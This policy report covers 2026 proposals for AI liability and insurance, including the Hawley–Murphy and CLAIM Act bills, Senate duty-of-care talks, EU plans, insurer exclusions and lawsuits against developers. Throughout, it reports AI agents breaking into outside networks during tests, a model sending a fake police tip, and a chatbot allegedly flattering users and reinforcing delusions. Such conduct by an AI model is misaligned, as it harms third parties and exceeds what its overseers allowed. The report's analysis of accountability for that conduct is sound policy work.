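Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September, and the White House announced that they had signed a set of safety commitments. The document made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and listed "layers of controls and audits" that companies should adopt. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A victim cannot sue a company for breaking a moral commitment, but could cite the document in a negligence case as evidence of what careful companies do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also argue that a company deceived its customers if it publicly promised safeguards it did not have.

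The administration soon took a harder line. On 9 October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and to remedy "any and all harm". Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The task force threatened unspecified consequences for companies that were slow to respond. A duty to remedy all harm, regardless of fault, would amount to strict liability, but a task force cannot create that duty by issuing a statement, and an injured person could not enforce the statement in court.

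### The gaps in existing law

Prosecutors would first consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. They must be prepared to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. But Johnson (2026) pointed out in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that nobody at the AI companies had told an agent to break into anything. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA for charges. He was also unsure that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

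Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in cybersecurity and AI, argued that the first company whose agent broke into another system could claim surprise, but that after several incidents no company can. This is a good argument that a developer was careless or reckless if it ran another such test without better containment. It is less convincing as proof of knowledge under the CFAA, because a company can know that agents sometimes hack without knowing that a particular agent is doing so now.

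Victims have a similar problem in civil court, because the CFAA lets them sue for damage or loss only if somebody violated it, and it expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software. They can sue under state tort law instead, but negligence law gives little protection against purely financial loss, which many hacked companies suffer. Eastland reported that few precedents establish who must pay for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be.

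Gabriel Weil, the law professor behind the Rhode Island strict liability bill, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it and yet "no one could be liable under current law". That can happen when nobody was careless or when the victim lost only money. But a developer that skipped an obvious precaution could still owe damages to a person its agent injured.

Legal experts also disagree about how to divide blame between the developer and the user. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. For example, a business might tell an agent to recover a debt, and the agent might break into the debtor's bank account. The question matters much less for the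 incidents that started the debate, because a company testing its own agent is both developer and user.

Bessent's principle that creators should be liable was therefore a better description of what some senators wanted than of existing law.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September

The day after the White House meeting, Hawley chaired a Senate homeland security subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. He argued that agents are products, and that a company that makes one recklessly should be responsible if it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. He had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

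Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was the main witness on liability. Johnson quotes him as saying that if readers replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on that summer's events, they would have "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". But hacking laws require proof of intent, a test that lawmakers wrote for human defendants. Ohm thought the FTC's powers and state tort law could fill part of the gap.

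According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm also recommended two changes. Congress could amend the CFAA to let consumers sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. It could also make developers and deployers strictly liable when a cyber incident involving AI leads to death or serious physical injury. Strict liability would avoid the problem of intent, but Ohm's version would cover few of the victims so far. Hugging Face, for example, could not have used it because a company cannot suffer a physical injury.

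The Future of Life Institute (2026) had made a broader case in July, in a summary of its model strict liability bill. It compared frontier development to blasting and storing explosives, and argued that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. It also argued that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms. The argument about evidence is strong for most AI harms, but it was weaker for the Hugging Face attack because long public reports had described it. However, a company that expects to be sued may publish less about future incidents.

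Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about China. Rick Scott of Florida said the United States had to stay competitive in AI, and Joni Ernst of Iowa did not want it to fall behind. Liability could burden American developers more than Chinese ones. A Chinese developer whose agent attacked an American company might owe the same damages in theory, but an American court would struggle to collect them. But a developer can reduce its liability for hacking by containing its tests better, which should cost far less than giving up a model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that requiring American developers to devote fewer resources to improving AI would also slow China's progress.

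Democrats at the hearing focused on mandatory safety standards. Andy Kim of New Jersey argued that the country could not rely on voluntary commitments alone. Richard Blumenthal promoted a separate bill with Hawley that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. The two had been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

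### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On 1 October, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley had said two days earlier that it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He also wanted to clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. It is easier to prove than intent but harder than negligence.

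The bill would amend the CFAA. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes different tests for operators and developers:

- An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer is liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Both could face criminal and civil liability. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for attempts and conspiracies. Murphy said executives could go to prison if their products caused harm.

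The developer's test looks more like negligence than the "reckless design" Hawley had described, because "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" are both terms from negligence law. The "should have known" part would be easy to prove against a frontier developer, since these companies test their models for hacking skills and publish the results. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. That standard is sensible for a lawsuit over damages but low for sending somebody to prison, so the final text might need a stricter test for crimes.

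The CFAA already allows private claims, so victims could normally sue over a new violation created by the bill. But the statute excludes claims for negligently designed software, and developers would cite that exclusion. The sponsors would have to remove or override it for private claims against developers to work.

Unlike the AI LEAD Act, the bill is well suited to addressing harm that occurs before a product is released, because a hacking law applies whether or not the software involved has been sold. It would probably cover an agent that escaped during a test, which would add some of the cost of such harm to the cost of development.

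Courts would find open-weight models harder to judge. Witnesses at the hearing discussed how users can strip the safeguards from a model they run on their own hardware. If a criminal did that and used the model to attack a water company, a court would have to decide whether safeguards that anyone can remove were ever reasonable. Opponents of SB 1047 had raised a similar problem. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had written to policymakers urging them not to ban open-weight models, which they argued help defenders and make AI more transparent.

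### The CLAIM Act draft

Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-written the draft Great American AI Act, went further than Hawley. On 7 October she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to her news release on Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care.

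This resembles the Rhode Island bill, which also focused on people who were not using the model. There is good reason to treat them differently, because a customer can decide whether an agent is worth its risks or choose a safer one, while a company whose network an agent attacks has made no such choice. The customer who was burned in the earlier example would probably gain nothing from the CLAIM Act, because she was using the home-repair assistant herself.

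Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability applies here too. An agent that can break into a network can also find weaknesses for the network's owner to fix. A developer that had to pay for every attack might weaken those skills or restrict who could use them. But a developer has more control over an agent in its own test environment than over millions of customers' conversations, so strict liability for escapes during testing would threaten fewer useful services than strict liability for bad advice.

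### The senators' duty of care

Republican senators Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted on 14 September that no text had been published. The publicly known details came from Senate aides and other people close to the talks.

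*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes terms under which developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the same terms, the government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

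The aides described a duty that the government would enforce, unlike the duty of care in negligence law. They mentioned no right for victims to sue, but victims suing under state negligence law might still have benefited from citing the developer's failure to meet the federal standard.

That benefit would have depended on a separate part of the proposal, which would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks of AI models. One aide's example was a criminal using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. A narrow version would have overridden statutes such as SB 53. It might also have overridden a later version of SB 813 that Newsom signed in 2026, under which California will designate independent organisations to assess frontier models. A broad version might also have blocked negligence suits over weapons attacks, much as the failed Illinois liability shield would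 have done.

The power to block a release could have cost developers far more than damages would. If a new model would earn $5 million a day, as in the earlier example, a 30-day block would delay $150 million of revenue.

The talks did not settle these questions. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported disputes over how far the bill should go and who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. OpenAI was urging Congress to act quickly, so industry opposition alone does not explain the delay. By 29 September the talks had reached a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI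 safety talks stall out in Senate*.

### One break-in under each proposal

Suppose that during a developer's tests, an unreleased agent gets into a hospital's network and disables the laboratory system for two days. The hospital spends $4 million on repairs and extra staff. One patient's test results arrive too late, causing a permanent injury for which a court would award $3 million.

Under existing law, the patient has to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused her injury. The hospital has to prove the same about its own loss, and may recover nothing if the court treats that loss as purely financial. Prosecutors would have trouble bringing charges because nobody at the company intended the break-in.

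Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, liability would depend mainly on the developer's safeguards. If the company had given the agent open internet access with nobody monitoring it, a state attorney general could sue, and perhaps the hospital could too. The company would owe nothing if it had used the best containment available.

Under the CLAIM Act, the developer would owe the full $7 million if the final text covered both kinds of loss, regardless of how good the containment was.

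The Senate negotiators' proposal would provide no payment to the hospital or the patient, and a $7 million accident might not count as evidence of catastrophic risk. But if officials concluded that the same agent could disable many hospitals at once, they could block its release. A 30-day delay would affect more than twenty times as much money as the victims lost in total.

| Approach | Standard of fault | Who could sue | Who would pay | Last reported step |
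|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law, as the White House preferred | Mainly negligence; knowledge or intent for hacking crimes | Victims in tort; prosecutors for crimes | Whoever was at fault | In force |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Recklessness for operators; lack of reasonable safeguards for developers | US and state attorneys general; perhaps victims | Developers and operators | Announced 1 October |
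| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | No fault required | Harmed third parties | Developers | Discussion draft released 7 October |
| Senate duty of care (Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune) | Failure to take reasonable steps against catastrophic risks | The government; no reported right for victims | Developers, through compliance and blocked releases | Talks at a standstill, 29 September |

Accounts differ on whether Senators Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill. Graham reported that they had, while Hawley's release, on Targeted News Service, only announced the bill.

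### Democratic plans after the election

Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November (Franzen, *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). They plan to introduce many AI bills when they take over in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The plans include independent testing of advanced models and stronger consumer protection. Lawmakers may also clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, but EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) noted that the reports did not name a specific bill. It is therefore unclear whether the party will adopt Trahan's strict liability, Murphy's safeguards test or another rule.

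House Democrats had also been preparing a select committee on AI with the power to subpoena witnesses and documents. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader, was reportedly open to the idea, though members of existing committees might resist losing their authority over AI. Even if Congress left liability rules unchanged, the committee's hearings could help injured people by making public the test results and internal emails that plaintiffs struggle to get. Preventing AI's worst harms was still on the party's agenda on 4 December, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

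The election made a liability law more likely, but Democrats cannot overcome a filibuster or a veto alone. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Even then, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take eleven Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if every member voted.

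Hawley's support for liability makes the first of these targets more realistic. Trump's position is harder to predict. His administration objected to new rules but also argued that developers should pay for the harm they cause, so he might accept a liability bill more readily than compulsory testing.

None of the three proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

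## Compulsory insurance proposals and the insurance market, 2020 to 2026

Compulsory insurance would help victims collect damages when a developer cannot pay. The European Parliament asked for it in October 2020, before any of the bills described so far. The Commission postponed a decision, and the main American bills left it out. Meanwhile, some insurers began to exclude AI from ordinary policies, and a few specialists started selling separate cover for it.

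### The European Parliament's plan

In 2020, the European Parliament voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the Commission to propose a regulation on AI liability. Its resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, included a full draft. The draft would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. The Commission would have kept an exhaustive list of those systems and reviewed it at least every six months.

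Suppose a delivery company in Lyon ran autonomous robots that a software firm updated and supported remotely, and the Commission had put such robots on the list. If a robot knocked down a cyclist, both companies would have been liable even if they had been careful. The delivery company would have needed liability insurance. The software firm would have needed business or product liability insurance, unless product liability law already covered its role. The Parliament's model was compulsory motor insurance.

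The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damaged property or serious immaterial harm that caused a financial loss. Each cap covered everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system. If the robot caused an accident that killed ten people, their families would have shared €2 million, or €200,000 each. The low caps would have made the risk much easier to insure, but they would have left most of the harm from a catastrophe uncompensated. The Parliament suggested that member states set up temporary compensation funds for exceptional cases, though it opposed a publicly funded scheme at EU level.

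A frontier developer that hosted and updated its own model might have counted as an operator. Under Article 4 of the draft, however, it would have been strictly liable and required to insure only if the Commission had listed the system as high-risk. For an unlisted system, it could have avoided liability by proving that it was not at fault. The Parliament had in mind machines that act autonomously among strangers, and admitted that these were still very rare and that insurers lacked data on AI risks. It feared that insurers in an unregulated market would charge too much and that operators would buy the cheapest policy instead of the best one. It proposed compulsory insurance without knowing whether anyone would sell it at a reasonable price, and wanted the Commission to work with insurers on better data and new products.

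### The Commission's postponement

The AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in 2022 did not require anyone to buy insurance. Article 5 would have required the Commission to review the directive five years after the transposition deadline. The review would have considered whether operators of certain AI systems should be strictly liable and whether they needed insurance, taking into account the effect on the use of AI, especially by small businesses.

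Since the directive could not have applied before 2028, the review would have come in 2033 at the earliest, thirteen years after the Parliament's resolution. Any duty to insure would then have needed new legislation. The Commission withdrew the directive in 2025, which ended the commitment to a review. The revised Product Liability Directive passed, but it does not require insurance either.

### American bills without an insurance requirement

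SB 1047 did not require developers to buy insurance or prove that they could pay damages, and neither do the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The AI LEAD Act deals with insolvent developers by letting victims collect from deployers.

Other state bills mostly concerned the right to sue. In *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk*, the lawyers Ryan, Vance and Boley (2026) described pending bills for an audience of insurers. A Michigan bill would let children harmed by certain chatbots seek punitive damages, and a Florida bill would let them claim up to $10,000 per violation. Several of the bills would increase what insurers might have to pay, but the lawyers described none that would require AI companies to buy insurance. They covered only selected bills, so a less prominent one may have included that requirement.

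Even a model bill designed to be tough on developers did not require them to carry insurance, although its findings describe harm too large for any single victim or deployer to insure against. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), which the advocacy group offered to state legislatures, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. These include events that cause at least 100 deaths, serious injury to at least 500 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers could not make their customers reimburse them, and a developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

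Under the model bill, the developer in the earlier example would owe the full $200 billion for its catastrophe even without proof of carelessness, but it would still be able to pay only $5 billion. Victims could also sue other developers that contributed to the model and a parent company that managed its development, but passive investors would owe nothing.

Weil wanted Congress to fill this gap. In July 2026, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, the successor to the draft Great American AI Act. It would require the largest developers to hire federally licensed auditors. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argued that Congress could turn this requirement into an insurance scheme with a single amendment. Under that scheme, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, while the insurers would judge how dangerous each developer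 was.

Under Weil's plan, a policy would run for a year and cover the whole company instead of one model. The insurer would reassess the developer before major changes, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish weights, and could make further cover conditional on safety improvements. The amendment might be short, but it would depend on insurers being willing to sell the policies, and many were becoming less willing to do so.

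### Exclusions, specialist policies and the developers' own cover

Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Older policies usually didn't mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for AI accidents they had never priced. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation. A narrower version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.

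In the earlier example, the hardware chain's insurer would probably have paid the burned customer's claim under an older policy. The chain would still be covered under the narrow exclusion, but under the broad one it would have to pay the claim itself. It would then have more reason to demand that the frontier developer reimburse it, or to stop offering the assistant.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to use their own wording to exclude AI liabilities. They needed permission because states supervise the wording of many policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions, so the requests are not proof that businesses had already lost cover. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International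 Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Allen (2026) expected exclusions to spread as clients renewed their policies.

Other companies saw a business opportunity. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London now back policies for losses from chatbot errors, Weil noted. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) listed four start-ups that help insurers price AI risk or provide dedicated cover: Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and his employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Much of the demand comes from businesses that want reassurance before buying a young company's AI product, so these policies mainly cover ordinary business losses, not catastrophes.

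Frontier developers have found it much harder to get enough cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Trout had earlier estimated that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and $300 million is 1.5% of that. In January 2026 Trout wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could buy sufficient cover because the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against the two companies had put insurers off.

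Large companies can also insure themselves through a subsidiary called a "captive". Google and Microsoft already have captives. A captive can set money aside for years with large losses, but it is a poor check on the parent's behaviour because the parent controls it. Smaller developers may not be able to afford a captive.

### Why insurers hesitate

Insurers usually estimate future claims from past ones. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the lack of historical data the core challenge of insuring AI. Trout thinks people exaggerate this problem, since every new risk starts without a loss history. Insurers can test an AI system cheaply by trying to make it fail, which they can't do with a nuclear reactor, and they already know what a copyright lawsuit costs.

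Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers had estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report had estimated one for every 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. But reactors change slowly, whereas an AI developer may replace its model several times during a single policy. Trout accepts that this is a difficulty and recommends continuous testing instead of annual questionnaires.

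Losses that hit many clients at once are a more serious problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of AI. It can expect ten losses a year, or $10 million in claims, and if the losses are independent, it will very rarely see more than 20. But if all 1,000 businesses use the same frontier model, one fault could harm them all. If such a fault has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected claims are still $10 million, but the insurer would owe $1 billion in a year when it happened. It would have to hold far more capital, and would charge its clients for doing so.

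Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not one developer's mistake that led to thousands of claims. A similar shared failure, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, followed a faulty software update and cost tens of billions of dollars worldwide, by Trout's estimate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, they quickly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major building projects stalled because banks would not lend without that cover, and the American government had to support the market.

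Insurers also struggle to predict how courts will rule. Because there are few precedents, as Eastland reported, an insurer may know how often a system fails but not how often its client will be liable. This uncertainty can also lead insurers to spend money on limiting liability instead of preventing harm. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with hacked clients, because the findings might have proved negligence. This reduced the insurers' expected payments, but the clients learned less about preventing the next attack.

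Strict liability would remove much of this incentive, because hiding evidence of carelessness would no longer defeat a claim. Trout compares it with the American laws of the 1910s that made employers responsible for workplace injuries. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Other changes in industry probably contributed, but the example shows why a law that clearly assigns liability can make insurance easier to sell even though it leads to more claims.

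### The four CSIS proposals

Allen's paper, published on 4 September 2026, treats the insurers' retreat as a threat to the American economy's use of AI. It proposes four remedies:

1. a national database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards
2. a working group of federal and state officials, which the association of state insurance regulators would convene before standard exclusions become entrenched
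3. a federal backstop for very large losses, introduced in stages and modelled on nuclear insurance
4. licensed independent organisations that would check AI systems against standards specific enough to audit

The database is the cheapest of the four, and Allen considers it necessary for the others. It would help most with common failures, such as chatbots that give wrong prices, because insurers could count them. It would contain few or no catastrophes, but if it included near misses, insurers could learn how often a developer's containment fails. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 showed that this question matters in practice.

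The working group would be useful mainly because of its timing. Once most insurers have adopted the same exclusion, a company that drops it may attract the riskiest clients. Regulators have more influence while insurers are still asking for approval. They could press for narrow exclusions, for instance, but could not easily force a private insurer to cover a risk it considered ruinous.

The government backstop would help frontier developers the most. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear plants carry private insurance, and all reactor owners must contribute after a large accident at any one reactor. In an AI version with invented figures, insurers might pay the first $1 billion, five developers up to $2 billion each, and the government the rest. A $200 billion catastrophe would then cost insurers and developers $11 billion and taxpayers $189 billion.

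If the government paid part of the compensation, victims would be paid, but the scheme would subsidise dangerous development unless developers covered the government's share. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes making developers buy cover from the government, at fees that rise with the risk they create. It argues that punitive damages would give developers a much less clear signal than fees would, and that a company might respond by hiring better lawyers. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, in proportion to the catastrophe that nearly happened. Fees have the advantage that developers would pay them before any accident, but a government agency would have to estimate the risk.

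Weil would disagree with Allen mainly over the independent organisations, which would have the same incentive to be lenient as SB 813's certifiers. He compares them to the agencies that banks chose to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that approves a dangerous model, by contrast, has to pay the claims. Weil points out that Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body that supporters of private auditors often cite, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when it made mistakes. Combining insurance with independent auditing would meet some of his objection if the insurer chose the auditor.

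### Help to adoption or restraint on development

Allen thinks insurance can speed up the adoption of AI. A hospital that cannot insure a diagnostic tool may refuse to buy it, even if the tool is better than its doctors at finding tumours. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* adds that insurers have a financial motive to help AI spread, because it gives them a new market. On this view, good public policy would make cover easier to buy and keep premiums low.

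Weil welcomes high premiums when the risk is high. If a developer has to slow down or change direction because it cannot afford its premium, he considers that "the system working". Trout likewise hopes premiums could slow the race between developers.

The two views are largely compatible because they concern different buyers. Cheap cover would encourage a hospital to use AI, while expensive cover would discourage a developer from risky training or releases. The views conflict over the federal backstop. If the government covered the largest losses for free, premiums would fall for everyone, including the developers whose behaviour Weil wants to change.

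Weil also argues that developers could easily afford insurance because they raise tens of billions of dollars. Premiums they can afford could still restrain them, as he hopes, by influencing particular decisions. Suppose an insurer charges $40 million a year for a model that stays on the developer's servers and $400 million if the developer publishes its weights. The first amount would hardly affect a company that spends billions on training, but the extra $360 million might persuade it not to publish.

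That effect depends on insurers being able to tell safe practices from dangerous ones. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will price policies in a way that encourages safety. Trout replies that even crude pricing helps. If premiums depend only on a developer's size and number of users, the developer pays more as it expands, but testing more carefully doesn't lower its premiums. Such pricing would slow careful and careless companies alike, so it is a weaker form of regulation than the one Weil describes.

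No private insurer could price the worst cases properly, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the catastrophe costs $2 billion or $200 billion. Weil accepts this limit and would keep direct public oversight of extreme risks. He also argues that precautions against smaller losses, such as better containment of agents during tests, would make a catastrophe less likely. That is plausible for an agent that escapes, but less so for a model that gives a terrorist useful advice.

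AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds to cover part of the remaining gap. Investors would receive interest in ordinary years and lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. The bonds would add capital that insurers do not have, and investors could demand higher interest from a developer they considered unsafe. But investors would have as little past data as insurers, and a developer not required to buy cover would have little reason to issue the bonds.

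## What the measures cost frontier developers by December 2026

By 5 December 2026 there was no public record of a frontier developer paying a penalty or damages under any of the new liability measures. Developers had paid, or were at risk of paying, billions of dollars under older law. Most of that money was for claims about copyright and harm to chatbot users, not the catastrophes that many of the bills addressed.

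### The measures against the three tests

A liability law adds a real cost if it goes beyond existing law, applies to development, and costs enough to change a decision about training or releasing a model. The table shows whether each measure meets the first two conditions. Its last column gives the largest documented payment, which is evidence about the third.

| Measure | In force on 5 December 2026? | Added exposure over existing law | Reaches development? | Largest documented payment |
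|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive | No, withdrawn in 2025 | None | Would have done so in part | None |
| Revised PLD | Rules apply from 9 December, where countries have transposed them | Software clearly covered, easier proof, no national caps | Partly, through products sold or put into service | None possible yet |
| California SB 1047 | No, vetoed in 2024 | None | Would have covered testing and release | None |
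| California SB 53 | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation | Partly, because developers must follow their own frameworks | None on public record |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Partly, as in California | None possible yet |
| California SB 243 | Yes | Actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | No, it covers chatbot operators | None on public record |
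| California AB 316 | Yes | Very little, since it removes a weak defence | Yes, it covers whoever developed the system | None on public record |
| State bills for strict liability or immunity | No | None | Would have covered developers | None |
| Bills and drafts in Congress | No | None | Varied; the hacking bills would probably cover tests | None |
| Compulsory insurance | No | None | Would have done so under Weil's plan | None |

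A confidential settlement would not appear in the last column. Penalties under SB 53 are less likely to stay secret, because the Attorney General has to sue for them.

SB 53's main cost so far is probably compliance. For example, a developer that employed 20 people at $400,000 a year each to write its framework, file reports and check that colleagues follow the rules would spend $8 million a year, eight times the maximum penalty for one violation. But the largest developers already did much of this work voluntarily, so only part of that spending would be due to SB 53. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an analysis for investors, listed compliance costs among the things Anthropic's prospectus should disclose, which suggests outsiders did not know the figure in September.

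The revised PLD is the hardest measure to judge. It is the only enacted measure that adds liability for a wide range of injuries caused by general-purpose AI. But it covers only products launched from 9 December 2026, so no developer could have owed anything under it by 5 December. A developer may, however, already have paid lawyers to rewrite contracts and prepare risk assessments.

### Anthropic's copyright settlement

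Anthropic's largest known legal cost came from a copyright lawsuit that three authors filed in 2024 over pirated books used to train Claude. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement that pays about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors and publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the books by then.

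AllMind reported that Anthropic paid an instalment of $450 million, plus interest, on 19 August. It owes another $450 million by 25 September 2027, or sooner if it completes a "qualifying funding event", which might include its planned stock market listing. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) gave 15 November as the expected date for the first payments to authors.

The judge who first handled the case had ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites. On that reasoning, a developer that bought the same books could have trained the same model without this liability. Anthropic therefore paid because of how it obtained its data. The settlement passes the second test more clearly than almost anything else in the table, because the data went into training. However, the liability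 bills did not cause it, since it rests on copyright law that existed long before them.

American copyright law makes large awards easier to win than negligence law does. Copyright owners can choose a fixed sum per work, up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proving what they lost. They also don't have to explain how a model reached a particular answer. The burned customer in the earlier example has to do both, and so does each later customer. SB 243's $1,000 per violation is somewhat like the copyright rule, but plaintiffs would have to prove 1.5 million violations to match the authors' $1.5 billion settlement.

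Anthropic faces more of these claims. Music publishers first sued in October 2023 over around 500 works, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*, which also reported a second and much larger suit. AllMind counted 21,231 works in the current complaint of one publisher, Concord, and its co-plaintiffs. At $150,000 each, they could claim:

21,231 × $150,000 = $3.18 billion

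The same works would cost about $64 million at the authors' rate of $3,000 each. The maximum is therefore a poor forecast, though the publishers may hold out for a higher rate. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell filed another suit on 28 August 2026.

Courts have also not authoritatively resolved how some copyright doctrines apply to AI training itself, as Anthropic acknowledged in a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). If higher courts ruled against the company, copyright could add far more to the cost of training than any liability bill that passed.

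### Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users

Families began suing chatbot companies in 2024 under ordinary injury law, including negligence and product liability. By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits. Florida had sued the company in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia had done so in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer.

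On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They alleged that the company built ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack.

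Phillips (2026) reported in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* that these cases rest on state consumer protection laws. Such laws forbid companies to deceive the public and were in place long before chatbots. They suit attorneys general because a state can argue that OpenAI misled users about ChatGPT's safety without proving that a particular faulty answer caused an injury. The complaints also concern AI agents that hack, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Eight states were therefore already trying to use existing law against rogue agents while Congress was still discussing who should pay for the harm they cause.

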